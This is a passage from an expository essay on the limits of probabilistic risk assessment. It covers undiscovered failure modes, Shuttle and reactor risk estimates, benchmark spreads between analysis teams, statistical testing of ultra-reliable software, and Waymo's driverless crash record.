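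The simulations would also need to change for a good driver. If emergency braking failed once in 100,000 times, 300 scenes would almost certainly contain no failures, and Laplace's rule would put the failure rate at 1 in 302. Hartsell and colleagues say that random scenes were enough for prototypes that crash often, but that better systems will need simulations aimed at rare combinations of conditions. They also acknowledge that bow-tie diagrams describe simple chains of events and cannot represent complex interactions, which Leveson considers most important.

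Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, try to make such estimates err on the side of caution. Their example is an autonomous aircraft about to land while vehicles are moving near the runway. Their monitor uses simulated runs to estimate how likely the situation is to change from one state to another, and gives each probability as an interval. If the chance that a truck enters the runway is between 10 and 30 per cent, the monitor uses whichever value in that range makes the landing look most dangerous. In their experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than ones that learned to raise alarms directly from the same amount of data.

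The monitor is guaranteed to be cautious only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. Skurka and colleagues also assume that the designer knows which states exist and which changes between them are possible, for example from the laws of motion. If a truck can reach the runway by a road missing from the model, the model has no interval for that event, so the monitor leaves it out of its risk estimate.

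## Whether undiscovered failures can be given a probability

An undiscovered failure, such as a truck reaching the runway by an unmapped road, is a problem for every risk estimate, whether an analyst makes it years ahead or a monitor makes it during the landing. Wortman and Kee (2022) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* that nobody can give such an event a probability, and that PRA therefore necessarily underestimates risk. If they are right, a calculated total risk can never show by itself that a system is safe enough. Their argument contains a mathematical mistake, but the part unaffected by it still poses a difficulty for PRA.

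### Three control rods in Texas

Their example is an incident on 18 December 1995 at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant. One of its reactors was running at full power when an electrical fault cut off its main transformer. The reactor shut down automatically by dropping 57 control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. Three of the rods stopped about six steps, or less than three inches, from the bottom.

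The rods had passed a test after the last refuelling, but the test timed only their free fall, up to the point where they began to brake, and these three stuck later than that. Investigators worked out that fuel assemblies already used for at least one cycle were becoming prone to buckling, which nobody had recognised as a problem in reactors of this type. The electrical fault, also unexpected, came from a wire pinched during maintenance.

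The incident did no harm, because the designers had given the rods more stopping power than they needed and the last few inches of travel added very little. The plant ran extra tests, and the manufacturer changed the fuel design. An analyst writing a PRA for the plant a month earlier could have included a branch for rods that fail to drop, but not one for buckling fuel.

### The argument in words and in symbols

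In plain steps, Wortman and Kee argue as follows:

1. An analyst can base a probability only on the information available at the time.
2. That information grows, and nobody can ever be sure that it is complete.
3. A safety system has to work at the moment when something goes wrong, so its average reliability is not enough.
4. If the thing that goes wrong also exposes an undiscovered failure mode, the information available beforehand does not cover it.
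5. The analyst therefore cannot give it a probability, leaves it out, and gets a total that is too low.

In their notation, X(t) is 1 if the protection works at time t and 0 if it does not. F(t) stands for all the events that the modellers know about by time t, and F for everything there is to know. F(t) can only grow. At time t, an analyst can work out

P(X(t) = 0 | F(t)),

which is the probability that the protection is out of action, given what people know by then. But what matters is whether it is out of action at T, the moment of the initiating event:

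P(X(T) = 0 | F(t)).

How often a safeguard is ready to run can be very different from how often it works when needed. A flood pump with its motor in the cellar may be ready to run on 999 days out of 1,000 and still fail in every flood, because the water reaches the motor.

Wortman and Kee accept that the second probability is well defined if T is a stopping time, meaning that at every moment t, the information F(t) is enough to determine whether T has arrived. The first snowfall of a winter is a stopping time, but the last is not, because nobody watching it knows that no more snow will follow. They say that the appearance of an undiscovered failure mode is not a stopping time either, and conclude that the probability is not well defined.

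This step is wrong, because a probability based on today's information does not require the event to be part of that information. A forecaster can give tomorrow's rain a probability today, and if only settled events could have probabilities, every probability would be zero or one. T only has to be part of the full model, with F and P, and Wortman and Kee themselves say that it is. The time when the next new failure mode turns up also looks like a stopping time after all, since at any time the plant's staff know whether one has turned up yet.

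But using the formulas requires knowing P, a probability for every event in F, and nobody can specify that for events nobody has thought of. So the analyst's difficulty is that the number is unknown, not, as Wortman and Kee claim, that it does not exist. This difficulty is still serious. They point out that analysts who use long-run failure rates implicitly assume that the system has already run long enough to reveal every important failure mode, and only a clairvoyant could know when that has happened.

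They also go too far in saying that quantitative risk analysis produces optimistic estimates "unconditionally". Leaving out a scenario can only lower the total risk estimate, since no probability is negative, but it can still be too high if the analyst has overestimated the listed risks.

### One more row in the table

An analyst who treats probability as a degree of confidence, and risk as a table of scenarios, can add a row for "some failure we have not listed" and give it a probability. In 1981, Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition of risk to deal with scenarios missing from the table, and described how to use Bayes' theorem for this. The evidence for the new row's probability is how often unlisted failures have turned up in similar systems.

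Project managers already make a similar allowance for unforeseen costs. The James Webb Space Telescope was estimated to cost $1.6 billion in 1996 and $8.8 billion in 2013, about 3.6 times as much after adjusting for inflation. A manager who has seen several projects overrun can set aside a reserve for the next one without knowing which part will go over budget.

Wortman and Kee concede part of the reply. They note that a PRA works with failures of function, such as rods that do not drop, and that each of these covers every way it can happen, including unexpected ones. A failure rate calculated from how often rods have failed to drop includes causes that nobody had identified at the time. This works only for functions that have failed often enough to estimate a rate.

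The reply supports only an estimate of how often undiscovered failures occur overall. In 1995, the South Texas operators might have used a record of surprises at other reactors to estimate how often to expect an unlisted fault in their shutdown system, and so how much spare shutdown capacity was worth having. They could not have learned from that record that they should inspect used fuel assemblies or time the last few inches of the control rods' fall.

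The probability of a particular scenario therefore still can't be estimated, which removes much of what makes PRA useful. Apostolakis values PRA mainly for showing engineers which failures to deal with first, and nobody can fix "some failure we have not listed". The extra row also doesn't show whether the unknown cause would disable one backup channel or both, a difference that changed the answer fifty-fold in the earlier pump example. The row can justify general protection, such as wider margins and more layers of defence, but Wortman and Kee recommend the same measures without assigning a probability to unlisted failures.

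The number also depends on which systems count as similar. This is Knight's problem of forming a group of instances, and it is worst for new technology. *The Increasing Risks of Risk Assessment* (Johnson, 2018) raises it for autonomous systems that use AI, where software has to respond to new situations using old training data.

### What happened to the Shuttle estimates

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2015), a NASA-funded paper, tries to estimate a value for the extra row from historical data. It counts risks that nobody had identified together with risks that analysts knew about but underrated. Most of its evidence comes from spaceflight, and the Space Shuttle is its best-documented case.

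| When | Basis of the estimate | Risk of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | Similar, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of part of the Shuttle | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis similar to that of 1995 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs, after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

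NASA lost two crews in 135 shuttle flights, or about one in every 68. The last risk estimates were close to this rate, but the analysts who made them already knew about both accidents. The 1983 estimate was better than several later ones, so the estimates did not steadily become more accurate as the methods became more elaborate.

Other analysts had applied the final PRA model to the Shuttle as it was at each launch. With hindsight, they put the risk before the first flight at about 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. Before Challenger's last flight in 1986, the programme's 25th, the estimate with hindsight was about five times the estimate without it. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times as high.

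Both figures are estimates from the same model, including the higher one, which Benjamin and colleagues call the actual risk. That figure may be too high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12 per cent chance of getting through its first 24 flights without a loss, which it did.

The factor of five is also problematic as evidence about undiscovered failures, because Benjamin and colleagues describe the risks behind both accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. A long run of successful flights had made people overconfident. The Shuttle therefore shows how badly analysts can underrate a known scenario, which is a different error from omitting one, and one that better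 testing might have corrected.

The hindsight estimates also rose and fell as NASA changed the vehicle. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40 per cent. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with federal regulations. As a result, more debris hit the orbiter, and the risk rose by about 80 per cent. The changes after Columbia cut it by about 35 per cent. Even a perfect PRA done before the foam change would have been out of date afterwards.

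### Reactors and rockets

Benjamin and colleagues compare the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the actual record. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with core melts at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the predicted risk.

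They attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. They say that Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the 1975 study had not considered, and that Chernobyl came from the kind of operator action that risk analyses left out. One accident from known causes in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's prediction, which suggests that the study was roughly right about the accidents it included and that its overall estimate was too low because it missed others.

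That result rests on only three accidents. If the 1975 figure had been exactly right, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more core melts by 2012. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The extra row in the table, based on the two accidents from other causes, would show one core melt in about 7,500 reactor-years, with an interval from one in 2,100 to one in 62,000.

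The choice of what to count matters as well:

- Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and Benjamin and colleagues count them as one accident because they had one initiating event. Counting reactors would raise the ratio from 4 to between 6 and 7.
- The 1975 study was about American light-water reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet reactor of a different type.
- The study had stressed both of the main causes of Three Mile Island, so it is debatable whether that accident was really missing from the list.
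- The tenfold ratio comes from a period chosen because it contains two accidents, which pushes up the rate.

Rockets have failed often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28 per cent of early launches (the first five of each system) failed to reach orbit, compared with 7 per cent of all launches up to 1999.

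For the systems they examined closely, the probability of failure fell with the number of flights n roughly as

p(n) = p(0) × exp(−0.018n),

which halves it about every 40 flights. They think the rate was so similar because every programme had the same policy of finding and removing the cause of each failure as soon as it showed itself. (The Shuttle's curve is again a product of the hindsight model.)

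This is good evidence for monitoring and adaptation, since engineers repeatedly halved the risk without having listed the failures in advance. But they learned by losing rockets. The American Atlas failed in ten of its first 19 flights, a failure rate nobody would accept from a reactor.

The rockets differed much more in their starting point than in how fast they improved. The early risk of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, developed under extreme time pressure, was about ten times what known causes would explain. The factor was about three for Atlas and about one for Delta. Delta's was low because it was based on the Thor rocket, which had already failed in five of its first ten launches and exposed most of the unknown problems. Few of these programmes had a PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from the failure record.

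### How much margin to leave

NASA's engineers routinely keep a reserve for cost, schedule and weight, but the agency did not require one for the probability of losing a crew. In its 2014 report, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and capsule could be significantly higher than calculated, especially on early flights. The panel asked for a healthy margin between the calculated and actual risk.

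Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large an allowance to make for unknown and underrated risk. They express this risk as a multiple m of the risk in the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

| Situation | Suggested m |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with signs that the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| New system, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | about 1 |
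| New system with a mixture of favourable and unfavourable conditions | about 2 |
| New technology or tight coupling, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least level with safety, managers who tend to work from the top down | about 4 |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology far beyond the designers' experience | up to 9 |

If the highest acceptable risk is L, the risk calculated in the PRA must not exceed

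L ÷ (1 + m).

Suppose NASA will accept one lost crew in 500 flights. If m is 4, the PRA's risk estimate must be no more than one in 2,500.

A rule like this is better than making the comparison without any margin, which amounts to assuming that the unlisted risk is zero. Two of the conditions, the managers' style and their priorities, also cover something Apostolakis thought risk assessments would leave out for a very long time. But someone has to judge these conditions, and the managers of a late and expensive project are unlikely to agree that they have put the schedule ahead of safety.

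Multiplying the known risk to estimate the total can also give a designer credit for removing risks that nobody has found. Benjamin and colleagues justify multiplying by saying that measures against known risks usually reduce unknown ones as well. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA photographed the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and this also protected crews against damage from micrometeoroids. They accept that a narrow fix would not have this effect. Suppose the known risk is 1 in 1,000 and the unlisted risk is four times that, so the total is 5 in 1,000. A narrow fix that halves the known risk leaves a total of 4.5 in 1,000, but the formula, still using m = 4, gives 2.5 in 1,000.

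Benjamin and colleagues offer the table as guidance and restrict it to full PRAs whose figures agree with long experience of comparable systems. They therefore assume that analysts can estimate the listed risks fairly accurately.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

European researchers have tested that assumption by having several teams assess the same chemical plant. In the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams got very different results, but the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail, according to Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*.

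*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a second attempt, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven experienced teams from different countries assessed a real ammonia store, which had one refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank and ten smaller pressurised ones. They received the same documents, visited the plant, shared the answers to their questions and then used their own methods. Six teams estimated how often each of eleven reference accidents would happen. In the table, a figure of 40 means that the highest estimate was 40 times the lowest.

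| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest estimate at first | After agreeing on common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Large leak from the feed pipe | 40 | 26 |
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

When two estimates for the same pipe differ by a factor of 20,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 140 or more. Much of the difference came from misunderstandings about the plant. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was always in use. For another pipe, the teams assumed lengths from 5 to 1,500 metres. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute some of these mistakes to the exercise itself, because the teams had little contact with the plant's staff.

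After the teams agreed on lengths and hours of use, the spread fell to a factor of 100 or less for seven of the eleven accidents. The remaining spread arose partly because some teams used different databases and some took different numbers from the same one.

For the unloading arm, five of the six estimates were within a factor of 40 of each other. The sixth was far higher because that team had divided the accident into four causes, including a truck that moves while still connected. The team could find data for only one cause and had to guess the rest, and those guesses made up most of its total. It may have guessed badly, but it also had the most complete list of causes, and the teams that left out causes they could not look up got lower estimates. This is the bias that Wortman and Kee describe, although here the missing causes were easy to imagine.

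The teams disagreed about consequences too. For a burst pressurised tank, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For all the accidents taken together, their estimates of the number of people affected in an accident that happens once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000.

The teams agreed much better about priorities. All seven found the most important hazards, and the six that used probabilities almost agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. The seventh team counted the barriers to each accident without estimating how strong they were, and its ranking was quite different. The exercise therefore supports Apostolakis's use of PRA to rank dangers but undermines confidence in its totals. Agreement among the teams does not show that their lists were complete, since seven teams with similar training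 can all overlook the same thing.

Stricter rules bring estimates closer together. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a Dutch comparison of five sets of tools, found that their results were largely within one order of magnitude, and expected little further improvement unless the law required analysts to follow the prescribed methods. But analysts who follow the same rules can agree and still be wrong. Researchers can check some of the physics by experiment. Between 2021 and 2024, 21 teams compared models of drifting ammonia with field trials from the 1980s and 1990s (*Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*). There is no similar trial for how often a well-built tank bursts.

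The NASA margins look small next to these spreads. Multiplying by four allows for missing scenarios only if the analyst's estimate for the listed ones is accurate to well within a factor of four. Most of the ammonia teams' estimates differed by more than that, even after the teams had agreed on their assumptions. PRAs for reactors and spacecraft are probably more consistent, because they have better data than the generic failure rates these teams used. But the analysts' own error bars are not a safe guide to the uncertainty. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier reliability exercise in which each team's stated range was much narrower than the spread between teams.

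### Flaws that reviewers can find

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, use benchmark exercises like these to reject the strongest claim for quantitative risk assessment, that its totals are accurate enough to base decisions on. They argue that a method cannot be accurate if different people get very different answers from it, and they report differences of up to six orders of magnitude. A weaker claim is that putting numbers on risk makes systems safer at a reasonable cost, compared with similar work without numbers. They find this claim plausible but untested.

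SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, describes PRA results for nuclear plants as a basis for discussion between regulators, companies and other experts, not as the true risk. A regulator who compares the total estimated risk with a numerical limit is treating it as more than a basis for discussion.

Rae and colleagues also list 78 flaws that can spoil an assessment, and sort them into four levels. At the first and worst level, the assessment is so badly documented that nobody can check it. At the second it is invalid, for example because it leaves out software or human error. At the third it is valid but inaccurate, and at the fourth experts can reasonably disagree about the data or the science. Between them, nine published reviews of real assessments reported all but two of the flaws, and Rae and colleagues had seen the other two themselves.

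Their most extreme example is an estimate of 10⁻⁷² for the probability that a mechanical containment system would fail when needed. The analysts had assumed that twelve bolts would fail independently, which implies a failure probability of about one in a million for each bolt. If even 1 per cent of each bolt's failures came from a cause that affected all twelve, the estimate would rise to about 10⁻⁸. The analysts had missed an obvious possible cause of this kind, a bad batch of bolts.

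Many missing scenarios are of this ordinary kind. Rae and colleagues cite a study that compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with the plants' later accidents and incidents. The analyses had significant gaps, mostly in management and design, with fewer in physical failures. Another study found that construction companies had overlooked hazards they could reasonably have foreseen from the industry's own records. Checklists and outside reviewers can reduce this part of the unlisted risk, because a failure that one analyst misses can be well known to engineers at another plant. They would probably have missed the buckling fuel in Texas.

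Rae and colleagues believe that quantitative assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, and they suspect that assessments without numbers have many of the same flaws. They advise using quantitative assessment to find ways to manage risk, and avoiding decisions that rely heavily on its accuracy. Engineers can rarely use experience to correct a wrong estimate of total risk, because a plant that runs for 40 years without an accident provides almost no evidence that its risk is one in a million a year. If the risk were one in a thousand a year, the plant would still have a 96 per cent chance of running that long without an accident.

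## How much operating experience a small failure probability needs

Forty years without an accident is very weak evidence about a risk of one in a million a year, and statisticians have a short rule for calculating how much it shows. The rule matters because counting failures seems to offer a way to settle the dispute. If nobody can list all the ways a system might fail, engineers could run it and count how often it fails.

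### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the p that would make such a clean record a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that p, the probability of failure per trial, is at most about 3/n. If p were larger, the chance of n trials without a failure would have been less than 5 per cent. For a plant with 40 accident-free years, the limit is about one accident in 13 years. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

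Showing that a system meets aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour requires three billion hours without a failure. One unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and a thousand units would need 340. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble later use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that somebody notices every failure.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

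Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, which means about ten billion hours between failures. A tester with one computer would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 computers the wait would be 114 years, and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten computers.

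Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one of six experimental programs, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Even if such trends continued all the way to the target, as they assumed, the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program.

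Another approach is to run several separately written programs and let them outvote a faulty one. The calculation of their combined failure probability works only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm this at such low failure rates. Apostolakis had relied on testing and on separately written programs to cover the gap that software leaves in risk assessment. Both may well make software safer, but neither can establish a failure probability as low as 10⁻⁹.

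Systems that rarely have to act can need less testing. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second. By the same calculation, a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually need longer for each input, and that the tester also has to work out whether each answer is right.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that 10⁻⁹ is not an absurd target. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure of a given critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems. They add that the aviation requirement excludes software faults, so the best-known target in the field does not apply to software, the hardest part to test.

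Debugging gets slower because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. During tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Total testing time rose from 22 times the estimate at that point to 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

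What can a failure-free run since the last fix show? A Bayesian starts with a prior belief about the failure rate λ. If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, then after t clean hours the probability of another s clean hours is

∫ e^(−λs) × t e^(−λt) dλ = t ÷ (t + s).

So a computer that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 90 per cent sure of surviving the 100 million hours that the fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly, it would first need to run for 900 million hours without failure. A more optimistic prior shortens the test, but that optimism has to be based on something other than the test.

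Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

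### The driving record

Cars don't need nearly as small a failure probability, because human drivers crash fairly often. In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, applied the rule of three to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

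By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough for an accurate comparison with human drivers on most kinds of crash. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (Thieme, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a 2022 workshop still thought driving enough miles for such a comparison would take an enormous amount of time.

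The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from Waymo's own research programme. It covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems.

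*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a newer study from outside the company, by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Companies had to report even scratches to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes that met this test over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

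| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Side impact or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |
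| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |

The overall result is solid, since even the top of the interval is 60 per cent below the human rate. The cyclist row is based on only three crashes, which is too few to tell whether the cars were much better than people or much worse. The evidence is clearer now that the cars have driven more miles. Waymo counts nine crashes that injured cyclists, where it would expect 65 from human drivers.

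None of the 64 crashes was fatal. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about one fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's lack of fatal crashes was therefore very weak evidence that its cars had a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

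The expected number of fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles is roughly six, but this estimate is uncertain because Waymo's mix of cities has changed. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. By this estimate, a count of zero or one would already be significantly lower than expected, but two would not.

The strong results have limits. About half the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Neither Waymo's current figures nor the IIHS study compares freeway driving, so they are not evidence about safety on freeways, from which California barred the cars in November.

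A new city also starts with little evidence about serious crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two on average, and there is about a 15 per cent chance that they would have had none.

### What a software update does to the record

A driverless car's software keeps changing, and strictly speaking each version is a new system with no operating record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. They see only one way to become confident in a fix, which is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Waymo's summer recall illustrates the problem, since its cars drove into another closed construction zone about three months after returning to the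 freeways.

Waymo pools the miles from almost all its releases in its comparison because splitting them by release would weaken the statistics. It uses a separate assessment before each release to decide whether the new version is ready.

The company's figures imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries where human drivers would have had about 58. A new release would have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is lower than the human rate. It would have to drive about 270 million miles without one, as many as all its predecessors combined, to show that it is no worse than they were. At five million miles a week, the first test would take about three weeks and the second about a year, by which time the company will have replaced the software.

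Monitoring can therefore fairly quickly catch an update that makes the cars as dangerous as human drivers, but it could easily miss one that doubles their rate of serious crashes. A bad release could also go unnoticed in the pooled figures, because all three serious crashes might have come from one version that drove 5 per cent of the miles and was no safer than a human driver.

In practice, engineers carry over some evidence from before an update, and discarding it all would be unreasonable if the update only corrects the map of one car park. After retraining a neural network, they can't determine from the crash count how much evidence still applies, so they have to make a judgement about the software.

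### Starting from a justified belief

One way to need less data is to bring in evidence from outside the test. Lorenzo Strigini, working with Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, does this without taking the safety analysis at its word. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident risk of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10 per cent turn out to have a risk of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of up to

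0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Safe flights reduce it, because a model with a one-in-a-hundred risk of crashing on each flight would probably crash within a few hundred flights.

Conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst prior that is compatible with what the analyst can justify. In a simple version, the analyst has a doubt x that the true risk is above the claimed value q, and no idea how far above. After n clean flights, the most damaging possibility is a risk of about 1/n, since a much worse aircraft would already have crashed. As long as n is well below 1/q, the probability of an accident on the next flight is then at most about

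q + x ÷ ((1 − x) × 2.718 × n).

For q = 10⁻⁷ and a doubt of 10 per cent, the table compares this with Laplace's rule, which assumes no prior opinion.

| Flights without an accident | Laplace's rule | Conservative bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 240,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 7 million |

Strigini adds that a backup argument can limit the danger of the first flights if it shows that the risk is below one in a hundred even when the main claim is false. After about 100 flights without failure, the backup argument no longer matters.

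The saving in operating experience depends entirely on the 90 per cent confidence in the claim. For airliners, someone could check that figure against the history of earlier certified models. Driverless cars have no comparable history, which is Knight's problem of finding a group of similar instances. A company that picks 90 per cent because it sounds cautious has only replaced one guess with another. One accident in the first 10,000 flights could also turn odds of nine to one in favour of the claim into about forty to one against it.

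Strigini also asks for "surprise-free operation under strict monitoring", so a surprise would count against the system even if it caused no accident.

### Simulating the rare cases

Engineers can also gather the missing experience in a simulator, but a faithful simulation of ordinary driving consists almost entirely of uneventful miles. Rare-event simulation produces dangerous situations more often than they really occur and then corrects the estimated failure probability for the difference.

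Suppose a car crashes once in a million encounters with other vehicles, and only when another driver cuts in very close on a wet road. Such cut-ins make up one encounter in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of them. An engineer who simulates ordinary encounters needs about 100 million to see 100 crashes. An engineer who simulates only these cut-ins needs about 1,000, and then multiplies the crash rate of 10 per cent by one in 100,000 to get the same overall rate of one in a million.

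The method needs 100,000 times less data because the engineer assumes a rate for the cut-ins and assumes that the car is safe otherwise. The simulator tests neither assumption. If the cut-ins happen once in 20,000 encounters rather than the assumed once in 100,000, the true risk is five times the estimate, but the calculated statistical error is no larger.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, want to turn estimates of this general kind into proofs. They think that proving a driverless car safe in every situation is impractical, and that ordinary simulation can badly understate the risk because it differs from the road. They propose proving that the residual risk is below a threshold θ:

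E[f(x)] < θ.

In this formula, x is a scenario, f(x) is 1 if the system is unsafe in that scenario and 0 if not, and E is the average over all scenarios, weighted by how often each occurs. Developers would then repeatedly improve the system and prove a lower θ.

This is a better target than "no crashes in simulation", and nobody has to list the scenarios one by one. But the average is the same sum as in PRA, with a row for every possible scenario, and the proof holds only if the weights are right. He and his colleagues suggest taking the weights from real traffic data and assuming the worst where people react to the system itself. Those data contain few of the rare events that matter most, so the modeller still has to make assumptions about them.

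Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about how the software handles the mistakes people make, but it cannot show whether the software would cause deaths in ways that people don't.

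### Testing the monitor

California requires 50,000 test miles without a driver before deployment. If a car completed them without a police-reportable crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 60 such crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. Most of the evidence for a small failure probability therefore has to come from operation after deployment.

That is a strong argument for releasing a system in stages and watching it closely. By the Bayesian formula above, a company that extends its clean record by a tenth has a 91 per cent chance of completing the extension without a failure. If it doubles the record in one step, the chance is 50 per cent. The first stage has no earlier record to rely on, so staging makes sense only where people can tolerate a failure during that stage.

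Regulators also need mileage data to calculate crash rates, but American companies do not have to publish it. The IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. The 1,692 federal records they started with described 977 incidents, and they say their method of reading each description is unsustainable as fleets grow.

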